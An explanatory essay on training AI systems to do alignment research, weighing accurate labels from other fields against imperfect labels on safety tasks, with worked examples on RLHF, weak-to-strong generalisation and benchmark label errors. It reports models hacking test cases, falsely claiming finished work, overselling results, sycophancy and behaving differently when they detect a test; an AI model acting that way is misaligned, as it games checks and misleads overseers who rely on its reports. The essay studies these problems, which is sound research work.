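# Strong and Weak Supervision for Training AI to Do Safety Research

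## Why training an AI to do safety research needs a choice of supervision

AI safety research studies how to build and use AI systems without serious harm. Much of it is alignment research, the search for ways to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend and to detect when it pursues something else. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, want AI systems to take over a large share of this work. Training a model to do this research requires a training signal, meaning the labels, demonstrations or scores that mark some outputs as good and others as bad. For much of safety research, no one can supply an accurate signal, because even experts cannot reliably tell sound work from work that only looks sound.

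A developer training an AI to do safety research can use strong or weak supervision. Strong supervision is a training signal that is accurate on the tasks it covers, usually because experts or automatic checks can establish the right answer. Such signals exist for hard problems in mathematics, software and the natural sciences, and the developer hopes that the skill and diligence the model learns there will carry over to safety research. Weak supervision is a signal with many or systematic errors, from a judge less capable than the model in training. That judge can grade the safety research directly, and the developer hopes the model will learn what the judge meant to reward, even where the judge actually rewarded something else.

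### How the plan to automate safety research arose

Researchers worried about supervision before any model could do research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed "scalable oversight" among five practical problems. One of its examples was a cleaning robot whose owner cannot answer a question about every object on the floor. A person could judge the robot's choices well enough, but not often enough. By 2022, the concern had shifted to whether people could judge the work well enough. In *What is the alignment problem?* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, wrote that the hard version of the problem concerns tasks "that are difficult for humans to evaluate".

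Around the same time, Leike came to favour handing alignment research to AI. Others doubted that AI could help much before it became dangerous. In 2019 the writer Wei Dai had asked whether an AI research assistant was as attractive a stepping stone as it appeared. Partly to make progress on this disagreement, the research organisation Ought ran the *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, which offered $200 to $2,000 for each contribution to a dataset of such tasks.

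Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sets out the argument for automation. It borrows Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, so if people could build the superintelligence directly, they could build the research AI too. The research AI's labour would then be faster and more plentiful than that of human researchers.

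OpenAI made this its official plan in 2023. Its new Superalignment team set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" (Transformer, *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, 2026). The plan was to develop a scalable training method, validate the resulting model, and stress-test the whole procedure, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Leike said the team would first align the automated researcher and then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence. The team later collapsed, and Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic.

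Anthropic and OpenAI report that AI already does a good deal of their research. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reported in January that Anthropic's Claude models wrote almost all of the research code and did most of the transcript reading. In September 2026, an Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models, and OpenAI claimed in "Research acceleration" to have an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction.

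### How a language model learns from a training signal

A language model first learns to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, a program goes through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. The later stages, which turn the model into an assistant or a researcher, are called post-training. The RLHF Book, a textbook on the subject, sorts them into three methods.

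In supervised fine-tuning, a person or another model writes a good answer *y* to a request *x* as a demonstration, and training raises the probability *p*(*y* | *x*) that the model assigns to that answer. The model learns formats and basic instruction following this way. Training doesn't separate the good parts of a demonstration from the bad ones, so if the person who wrote the sample experiments tended to leave out the control group, the model becomes more likely to leave it out too.

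People often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write one, and preference tuning relies on this. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, called the reward model, which gives any new answer a score *r*. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where the logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the main model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

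The formula also shows which rater mistakes do the most harm. Suppose raters pick the better of two experiment designs four times in five and err at random otherwise. The fitted difference in score is then ln 4, about 1.4, which still favours the better design. Now suppose raters reliably prefer whichever design has the longer statistical appendix. The reward model learns to score long appendices highly, and reinforcement learning then produces them. Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes, but it only makes the reward model fit a systematic error like this one more closely. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2024), called the reward model "just a vibe check" that measures what raters tend to like rather than whether the answer solved the problem. He added that if RLHF runs long enough, the model ends up gaming the score.

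Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program instead of raters wherever the result can be checked automatically. The model earns a reward for reaching the known answer to a mathematics problem, for example, or for writing code that passes a set of tests. But the program checks only what its author thought to check. Leike writes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "loves hacking test cases", meaning that it got tests to pass without solving the problem they were there to test.

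The habit persists in newer models when a task allows it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, collects results on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt finds that current models oversell their work on tasks that are hard to check, and he expects that the main cause is how training graded such tasks. His explanation is an informed guess, since developers don't disclose the details of their training runs, but it is what we would expect from the mechanism above.

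### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

The task limits how good a signal can be. In 2024, Leike proposed placing tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. As Bowkis and colleagues describe the distinction, a crisp task has clear success criteria, so someone can verify the result and experts reliably agree on it. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

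Safety research has tasks all along this spectrum. Fixing a bug in an experiment's code is crisp, since the code either runs correctly or doesn't, and so is proving a theorem about a training method. Improving a model's result in an automated audit is less crisp. One AI tries to provoke the model into misbehaviour and another judges the transcript, which gives the researcher a clear number, but people can disagree about whether that number measures what matters. Reading the long record of an AI agent's actions and deciding whether a human came to harm is fuzzy (an example from Leike's 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Working out what a published result implies for other models is fuzzier. The fuzziest task is judging whether all the evidence together shows that a new model is safe to release.

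A task is hard to supervise when it lacks clear criteria of success and human judgement on it is also systematically flawed. The first condition isn't enough by itself. Hardly anyone could write down exact criteria for whether a photograph contains a bus, yet people answer the question almost without error, so they can supply good labels for it. Science has many tasks that meet both conditions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, so a model trained in 1880 on the approval of leading physicists would have learned to assert that the aether existed. Physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

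Physics recovered because experimental results kept contradicting the theory. Safety research may have no equally good way to recover. Griffin (2026) argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that feedback on a piece of work can be direct, as when a doctor gives a patient a new drug, or safe, as when a chemist tests the drug in a petri dish, but often not both. Research that aims to make models more capable mostly avoids this problem, because a bad idea eventually leads to a poor benchmark score and does little harm. But safety researchers can't release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the weights, so they rely on proxies such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity. Concluding from any of these that a model is safe takes a fuzzy judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues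 argue that errors in that judgement could go unnoticed until after release.

Researchers disagree about how much of safety research is hard to grade. Carlsmith sorts research by how it can be graded. Some of it is graded only by whether a number went up. He thinks a lot of alignment research resembles ordinary empirical science, which people have a good record of evaluating. The rest is conceptual and can only be checked by thinking hard about it, and people have a much poorer record of evaluating research that way. Leike is even more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved*, where he says that decisions of taste take up only a very small part of the time his field spends on research and that several areas already have usable metrics. Bowkis and colleagues answer that tasks that look clear-cut are full of judgement calls. For example, someone who automates the search for bad behaviour in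 a model still has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

Leike may well be right about the hours, but the share of hours seems the wrong measure if a few judgements at the end decide whether a company releases a model. He also reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although it devoted a good part of its 2025 oversight research to them. His team's best guess is that reasoning does not help with the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels, so their techniques had little to improve.

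### What separates strong from weak supervision

One hard-to-supervise task, adapted from Bowkis and colleagues, is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. This is the target task, the work the trained model is ultimately meant to do. A good design has to catch a model that tells the truth whenever it suspects a test and lies otherwise. No answer key exists, and a design that misses dishonesty may look exactly like one that correctly finds none.

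A developer could train the model on a gradable substitute, predicting the results of existing honesty tests. For example, a test might ask a model about facts it has been shown to know, under instructions that give it a reason to lie, and count the lies. The model in training reads the test's description and forecasts the count. The labels are accurate because anyone can run the test and grade the forecast. There is some reason to expect the skill to transfer to designing new tests, since both tasks concern the same behaviour and good forecasts may require understanding what makes models lie. But if the existing tests fail to measure honesty, a model can learn to forecast their results very well and still be poor at designing new ones.

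The developer could instead train on the target task itself. The model proposes experiments, a weaker AI writes a critique of each, and a human reads both and gives a grade. The labels now concern the right task, but some of them are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues mention a mistake that an AI researcher might make but a human researcher probably would not. The AI saves the experiment under a file name containing the words "scheming test", where the model being tested can see it and realise that this is a test. A grader who reads only the write-up misses the mistake and gives full marks. If graders always miss it, training does not tend to remove it and may well reinforce it, because a model that knows it is being tested produces the tidy, reassuring results that graders like.

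In this example, the accuracy of the labels is separate from the distance between the training tasks and the target task. Accuracy covers how often the labels are correct and whether their errors are random or systematic. Distance covers differences in subject, in difficulty and in how clear a right answer is, and it has no agreed unit. Forecasting honesty tests is much closer to designing them than solving an organic chemistry problem is, though both gaps are of the same kind.

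Each label takes money or expert time, and a more accurate label does not always take more of either. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem for almost nothing and be right every time, while a panel of senior researchers might spend a week on an experiment design and still misjudge it. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback, which makes expert time scarce. *Benchmarking real work*, a proposal for testing AI systems on fuzzy software tasks, offers one way to use less of it. Engineers turn a job into a test right after finishing it, because someone who has just done the work can grade another attempt in far less time than someone new to it.

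| | Accuracy of labels | Distance from target task | Cost per label | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong supervision on other fields | High | Large, or unknown | High with expert graders, low with automatic checks | Between the training tasks and the target task |
| Weak supervision on the target task | Limited, with systematic errors | Little or none | Low with AI graders alone, higher with an assisted human | Between the labels and the truth |

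A developer can mix the two kinds of supervision, for instance by training the AI to forecast the results of honesty tests and then having assisted humans grade a sample of its experiment designs to see whether the skill carried over. No developer can measure either gap directly on the target task, because that would require the accurate labels the task lacks. Researchers therefore study both gaps on stand-in tasks with known answers. They may hide an expert's labels from less expert graders, which Leike calls sandwiching, or let a small model supervise a larger one. The results apply to safety research only to the extent that the stand-in tasks resemble it.

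## The case for accurate expert labels on hard tasks in other fields

People who favour strong supervision in other fields worry less about whether its lessons carry over to safety research than about training on grades from people who may not be able to tell good safety research from bad. A model trained on such grades may learn to repeat what the graders already believe. Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) calls this concern "garbage-in, garbage-out" and credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two critics of the plan to automate alignment research. Clymer answers that a grader can judge whether someone is investigating a question well without knowing the answer.

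### Training for truth-seeking

Clymer wants an AI that improves its beliefs as well as the best humans can and then reports them as faithfully as a top expert would. Training starts with research questions, and graders score how the AI updates on evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. One of his example questions is how student loan policies will affect university enrolment. Suppose the AI first expects cheaper loans to raise enrolment, then finds a country where loans became cheaper and enrolment stayed flat. A grader who doesn't know the right answer can still see whether the AI lowered its estimate sensibly, ignored the finding, or abandoned its old view because of a single case.

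Clymer would avoid questions like whether to legalise guns, because graders with strong opinions would reward agreement and the training would turn back into ordinary RLHF. He compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who nudge the stone but never place it on the target. He would also train several AIs under slightly different conditions. When the developer faces a real decision, such as whether to deploy a model, this "parliament of advisors" would do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate and give a combined answer.

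Clymer admits that some bias will remain. A grader who has hardly thought about the minimum wage may still mark down an argument about it because of a general preference for small government. But he only needs AIs that reach better conclusions than people would, and people have the same biases. At the least, developers could train AIs to imitate the most reasonable thinkers of every political camp and let them research and debate for a long time. This seems a fair answer for biases that differ between graders, since the AIs can resolve those through debate, but it doesn't help with a mistake that nearly all graders share, like the nineteenth-century belief in the aether.

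A commenter on the post pointed out that critics who predict "slop" from AI researchers mean work with subtle faults that people struggle to tell from quality work. Clymer replied that AIs trained to look for subtle faults will find them, insofar as humans can identify the subtle mistakes the AIs make. That is a large condition, because graders can only reward an AI for catching the kinds of fault they can catch themselves, and the developer has to hope that it will catch other kinds too.

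### Accurate feedback further from the final use

Ryan Greenblatt proposes a similar idea in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), which considers what developers would need before leaving nearly all safety work to AIs. If they train a model on tasks that closely resemble the final work and grade those tasks badly, the model learns to behave in ways that score well but that nobody wants. It then behaves the same way in the final work because the situation looks the same. Greenblatt's most straightforward remedy is to train on tasks where accurate feedback is easier to give, even if they are less like the final work.

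He lists this as one option among many, including training on tasks as close as possible to the real ones. He also doesn't think accurate feedback is always enough. A model may come to like whatever went along with success in training, such as having more options, and carry that preference into work where it does harm. Better labels don't remove this problem, and training tasks unlike the real ones can cause it as easily as similar ones.

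Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more optimistic about how far training carries over to new tasks. In Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared reinforcement learning with early pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of text, mostly fan fiction as he remembers it, and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad range of web pages and began to do things no one had trained it to do. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could roughly continue the pattern, which amounts to a simple linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is on the same path. Developers began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks, and he expects generalisation to increase as the set widens.

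Patel objected that Amodei's focus on tasks with checkable results suggested he lacked faith in generalisation. Amodei answered that his company already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". He still had a little doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. If he is wrong, models will master all the tasks with checkable results but only some of the others.

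Amodei also said that scores on mathematics contests and a wide variety of other tasks rise log-linearly with training time, so each doubling of training time adds about the same number of points. This is evidence that models keep improving at the tasks they practise, but we would need separate measurements to know how much of the improvement carries over to other work. The comparison with pretraining is also weak in one respect, because a broad collection of web pages includes text about nearly every subject, including safety research, while even a very broad set of gradable tasks leaves out the tasks that nobody can grade.

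### Ability and disposition

Developers hope this training will improve both a model's ability and its disposition. Ability covers research judgement, forecasting and calibration (things a calibrated model calls 70% likely turn out true about 70% of the time). Disposition is whether the model tries hard and reports honestly when nobody can check its work.

There is a fairly good case that this training would improve a model's ability to do safety research. Greenblatt lists several easily scored activities that draw on the skills safety research needs: forecasting, making decisions in games under heavy uncertainty, and some kinds of research taste. He expects these skills to transfer at least in part. Developers could also test which training tasks improve the skill they want and then train on more of those.

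Clymer also argues that ability will transfer by the time it matters. An AI might manage month-long projects, like a university student, and still be incapable of a ten-year discovery. But such an AI wouldn't yet be catastrophically dangerous, so he thinks we can assume that ability eventually generalises. Clymer treats ability as a single quantity here, though Greenblatt suggests that AIs might become very good at AI development and a few commercial niches while remaining poor at key safety work until they are extremely capable. Greenblatt even thinks it possible, though unlikely, that AIs could take over before they could fully automate safety research. Such uneven progress seems a realistic worry, because capabilities work is easier to score than safety work.

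In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua calls truth-seeking training his current favourite remedy for overconfident AI, but he worries that good forecasters may not be well calibrated about their own work. For example, a model could be well calibrated about elections and still overrate its own experiments.

The claim about disposition is harder to support, because two models can earn identical grades for different reasons. One might double-check its results to get the right answer, and another because its work is likely to be graded. Both check their work on every task that can be graded and get full marks, so training favours neither. Their behaviour differs only on tasks that nobody can grade, where the developer has no accurate labels.

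Clymer accepts most of this. He imagines an AI that learns far more than any human about the minimum wage and then tells politicians whatever fits the prevailing ideology. This behaviour is consistent with its training, which taught it to make its reasoning look reasonable to humans. He finds it plausible that AIs will be egregiously sycophantic by default. A commenter added that an AI could tell original research from work that humans know how to evaluate, unless developers withheld so much knowledge from it that they severely limited its usefulness as a research assistant.

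Greenblatt suspects that training on behaviour may be a very bad way to get AIs to try hard at conceptual work where humans are confused or disagree. An AI might spend the equivalent of thirty years on such a problem and make much less progress than people would in that time, even if no single answer looked bad.

Accurate labels do help with disposition in a more limited way. If every label were right, the overselling that Greenblatt finds in current models would never be rewarded, so a model would at least not learn it from its grades. Greenblatt is also somewhat hopeful because most humans learn mainly from feedback on their behaviour and are often confused in areas without clear answers, yet still seem decent enough that he would trust the best of them with the work.

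Clymer claims only that truth-seeking will extend to harder tasks if the AIs don't start out egregiously misaligned and can stay aligned, perhaps by monitoring one another for drift. A commenter objected that all AIs trained to look well-behaved will look well-behaved, and that there are many messy states between earnest work and deliberate scheming, such as not knowing what one wants. Clymer replied that humans are like this too, and that their institutions often move in reasonable directions anyway. The commenter answered that most groups of people assigned to solve alignment would eventually decide to do something else.

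Clymer concludes that developers need separate research advances to rule out egregious misalignment, and Greenblatt assumes for most of his essay that someone has dealt with scheming. Their proposals therefore depend on the model already being roughly honest more than they make it so.

### How developers make accurate labels

The simplest method is to have experts write problems with definite answers and have other experts check them. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of hundreds of original mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and earns one point only if the answer is correct. Epoch AI uses the set to test models, but developers can write training problems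 in the same way.

A correct answer can come from bad reasoning, as when a student cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes how this affects a verifier, the mathematical counterpart of a reward model, which estimates whether a solution is correct. A verifier trained only on final answers learns to accept lucky solutions along with sound ones. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) therefore had people mark every step, and trained a verifier to predict the resulting 800,000 marks. With it, their system solved 78% of a representative sample of test problems from MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, and beat final-answer grading by about 8%.

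Clymer's graders would do something similar for research when they score each change of belief, though this is harder than marking algebra. When a model acts in the world over many steps, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers then have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. Some developers reduce human marking in mathematics the same way. *LeanPRM* (2026) explains that the Math-Shepherd method has a model continue a solution several times from a given step and rates the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. The method only works if someone knows the right answer.

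In forecasting, the developer can ask whether something will happen by a certain date, have the model give a probability *p*, and score the answer after the date passes. A common choice is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower is better. If the model's actual estimate is *q*, its expected score by that estimate is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*. For example, a model whose actual estimate is 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.30 if it reports 100%. The model therefore does best by reporting its actual estimate, and the score doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. This is about as close as a label can come to rewarding honesty directly, but it works only for questions whose outcomes become known.

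It is also slow, and Hua doubts that there will be enough forecasting data to train on. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* proposes having AI generate and automatically resolve large numbers of forecasting questions. That would give more labels, but they would be somewhat less accurate because an AI would decide what happened. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* raises this problem more generally, since developers who rely on AI judgements need some way to make sure that subtle errors in the first systems shrink rather than compound.

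Completed research can supply labels faster, because the results are already known. Developers give a model only what was published before some date and compare its conclusions with what researchers later found. For example, a model given only physics published before 1880 would earn credit for doubting the aether if it were graded against the result of Michelson and Morley's later experiment. Clymer suggests holding out data from after 2020, and Greenblatt suggests using fields with a long record of human research, such as string theory. Both propose this mainly as a test, but developers could also train on the comparison. Greenblatt warns that similarity to the human answer is a flawed measure, because the best answer may differ from the best human guess.

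### How accurate the labels are

The case for strong supervision assumes that the answer key is right, but two well-known sets built by experts turned out to have many errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted all 350 problems, but after a thorough human review, the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed another 12.

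The hardest tier, which holds research-level problems, had errors in 19 of its 50 problems, about the same rate as the easier tiers. But Epoch AI removed 7 of those 19 and only 5 of the 128 faulty problems in the easier tiers, perhaps because research-level problems are harder to repair.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each taken from a real fault or request in one of twelve open-source projects. A model has to change the code without seeing the tests that will grade it, which check that the change fixes the problem and breaks nothing else. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three expert engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. In February 2026 it published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed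 each of these, and they found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. In one case the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other bugs that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

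OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because models struggled with them, so the error rate for the whole set is probably lower. But even if every other task is sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) are faulty. An excellent engineer with no inside knowledge could then expect to score about 84% at best. The top score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on the set, and Epoch AI now rates it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

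The two sets probably differ in how much harm they would do in training. A miscalculated answer to a mathematics problem is close to random noise, so a correct solution goes unrewarded but the model learns no pattern from it. A test that requires unstated details is a systematic error that can teach a model to guess or remember what the original programmer wrote. OpenAI saw signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the project's release notes that the task description didn't explicitly require. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

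Expert labels can still be useful despite both results. Most FrontierMath answers were right, and Epoch AI could fix most of the rest. But both sets had unusually careful review. A training set with many thousands of tasks probably gets much less review per task, so its error rate may well be higher.

### When models outscore the experts who grade them

Errors in the answer key do more harm as the model improves. Suppose that 90% of labels are right, that the model and the labellers err independently, and that they never make the same mistake. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly disagrees with the labels on 46% of them, and it is right in only about one in eight of those disagreements, so training on the labels will mostly correct it. A model that answers 95% correctly disagrees with the labels on 14.5% of questions, but it is right in about two-thirds of those disagreements,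 so most of the corrections it receives are wrong. The same labels have become weak supervision, because the labellers are now less capable than the model.

FrontierMath already shows part of this, since AI helped find errors that the experts had missed. One response is to let experts use AI when they make the labels, but that brings strong supervision closer to the methods its supporters hoped to avoid. Supporters also argue that experts don't have to know the answer if formal checking or hindsight can supply it.

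Formal checking is the cleaner method. A mathematician or an AI writes a proof in the precise language of a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks that every step follows. Nobody has to know in advance whether the statement is true. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AIs this way on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI passes only by proving or disproving the conjecture in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). Epoch AI has since counted 17 of the problems as solved, with or without AI. This kind of grader can still check a model's work when the model is well past human ability, but the model can learn little from it while nearly every attempt fails.

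Lean can also help grade proofs written in ordinary language. *LeanPRM* uses Lean instead of a human marker to label each step, then uses the labels to train a verifier that reads the written proof. Even if the labels are excellent, the verifier is still a model making predictions, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* warns that a model trained against such a verifier can learn to game it. That paper favors programs that check each step directly. Both approaches require someone to state the question formally first, and nobody knows how to do that for a question like whether a model is honest.

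Hindsight can settle questions that no one can state formally, but the model must not already know how they turned out. The audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how hard that is to guarantee with published material. Greenblatt suggests filtering the training data, or training a model from scratch on data with a very early cutoff. He also points to unpublished research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which do conceptual work on AI risk, both have some, and it may resemble the research developers want from AI that is hardest to check. A developer could test whether a model reproduces those findings or improves on them. If the model reached a different conclusion, though, someone would still have to judge whether the model or the original research was wrong.

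## The case for imperfect labels on the safety tasks themselves

Supporters of weak supervision would rather train on the safety research itself, even if some of the labels are wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI's Superalignment team, makes the best-known argument for this. It proposed that a weak supervisor only has to indicate which of a strong model's existing abilities the developer wants, without teaching the model anything new.

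### Eliciting what the model already knows

A model that can write complicated code probably also represents, somewhere in its internal activity, whether the code does what the user asked for. The developer's problem is then elicitation, which means getting the model to use knowledge or skill it already has. Elicitation should work with less accurate labels than teaching the skill from scratch would require.

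Suppose a grader marks 1,000 statements as true or false and gets 700 right. A model that already represents whether a statement is true can match 700 of the labels by using that concept. Training may well lead it to do so if the other concepts it could easily learn match fewer. But predicting what this grader would say matches all 1,000 labels, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the model might learn to do that instead. They call the better outcome, in which the strong model outperforms its weaker supervisor, weak-to-strong generalisation.

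Unlike training in other fields, training on the safety tasks themselves doesn't require skills to transfer from one kind of task to another. A model that will design honesty tests practises designing them, instead of forecasting the results of existing ones. In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues found that even transfer from easy to hard tasks within one field can fail. They trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before the training, or slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. The researchers were unsure whether this experiment or the one with wrong labels was closer to what developers will face.

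### A small model in the supervisor's place

Burns and colleagues tested the idea on tasks with known answers, using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on the correct labels for half of the data. This model, the teacher, then labelled the other half, with mistakes. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. This third score is the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

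PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, then PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A student that copies its teacher scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling model scores 1. The ceiling model is trained on correct labels, so nobody can compute PGR for a task that has none.

The researchers chose three families of task. For the language tasks, they turned 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment into yes-or-no questions, for example whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. In the chess puzzles, the model has to find the best next move in a position. In reward modelling, it predicts which of two replies a human rater preferred, using comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

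| Task family | PGR with plain training on the teacher's labels | Effect of a larger student | Method that helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language classification | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps | PGR falls | Teachers of intermediate size |
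| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Little improvement | Extra training on the conversations, without the ratings |

Students beat their teachers in nearly every pairing, although nothing in their fine-tuning identified the teacher's errors. When GPT-4 was the student and the teacher was at about the level of GPT-2, plain training typically recovered about half of the performance gap between them on the language tasks.

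The results were weakest on reward modelling, where the students recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Of the three tasks, this is the most relevant to safety research because the model has to judge how good a piece of work is, much as it would when grading research. The chess results also show that a positive PGR can overstate the method's benefit. Some students with much weaker teachers played worse than the same model did without fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

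One of their measurements supports the elicitation argument fairly directly. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts an answer from a weighted sum of a model's internal activity. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe fitted with correct labels got 72% right on the original pretrained model. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on the weak labels, the same kind of probe got 78%, while a model fully fine-tuned on correct labels got 82%. Training on partly wrong labels had therefore made the right answer easier to extract from the model's internal activity. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, so the student's internal activity contained information that its answers didn't reflect, though fitting the probe required correct labels.

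### Letting the student disagree with its teacher

Plain training pushes the student towards every label, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues tried to counter this by changing the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Let *w* be the teacher's probability that the answer is yes, *s* the student's probability, and *ŝ* the student's own answer rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no. Their confidence loss is

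(1 − α) · CE(*s*, *w*) + α · CE(*s*, *ŝ*)

CE is the cross-entropy, CE(*s*, *q*) = −*q* ln *s* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *s*), which is smallest when the student's probability *s* equals the target *q*. The term with *w* is ordinary training on the teacher's labels. The term with *ŝ* trains the student to be more confident in its current prediction. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

The two terms together act like a single target of (1 − α)*w* + α*ŝ*. Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.3 and the student 0.9. Plain training pulls the student down towards 0.3, so it learns to agree with the teacher. With α = 0.75 and *ŝ* = 1, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and the student can keep answering yes. The loss preserves the student's answer whether or not it is right, so it helps only if the student is right in most of the cases where it confidently disagrees.

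Two details make this more likely to work. The researchers raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, so the student at first learned the task mainly from the labels. They also set the cut-off for rounding so that half of each batch counted as yes. This matched the equal numbers of yes and no answers in their datasets, and presumably kept students from drifting towards the same answer for everything. The cut-off made little difference for most pairs of models, but it helped a lot in a few settings.

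On the language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, and in a handful of settings they matched the correct answers more often than the labels they had trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect something like this. Its analysis suggests that, under cross-entropy, a student is more likely to beat its teacher if it spreads its probability less evenly over the possible answers.

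The method also did slightly worse than plain training for small students, and it helped little or did harm when teacher and student were close in size. It did badly on datasets where larger models score worse even with correct labels. The cut-off requires the developer to know roughly how often each answer is correct, which Burns and colleagues thought practical only for tasks with a few possible answers. A developer could perhaps use the method to train a judge that decides whether an experiment design is sound, but it offers much less help in training a model to write the design. Burns and colleagues tried one variant that might suit open-ended writing better, but it performed poorly compared with the main version.

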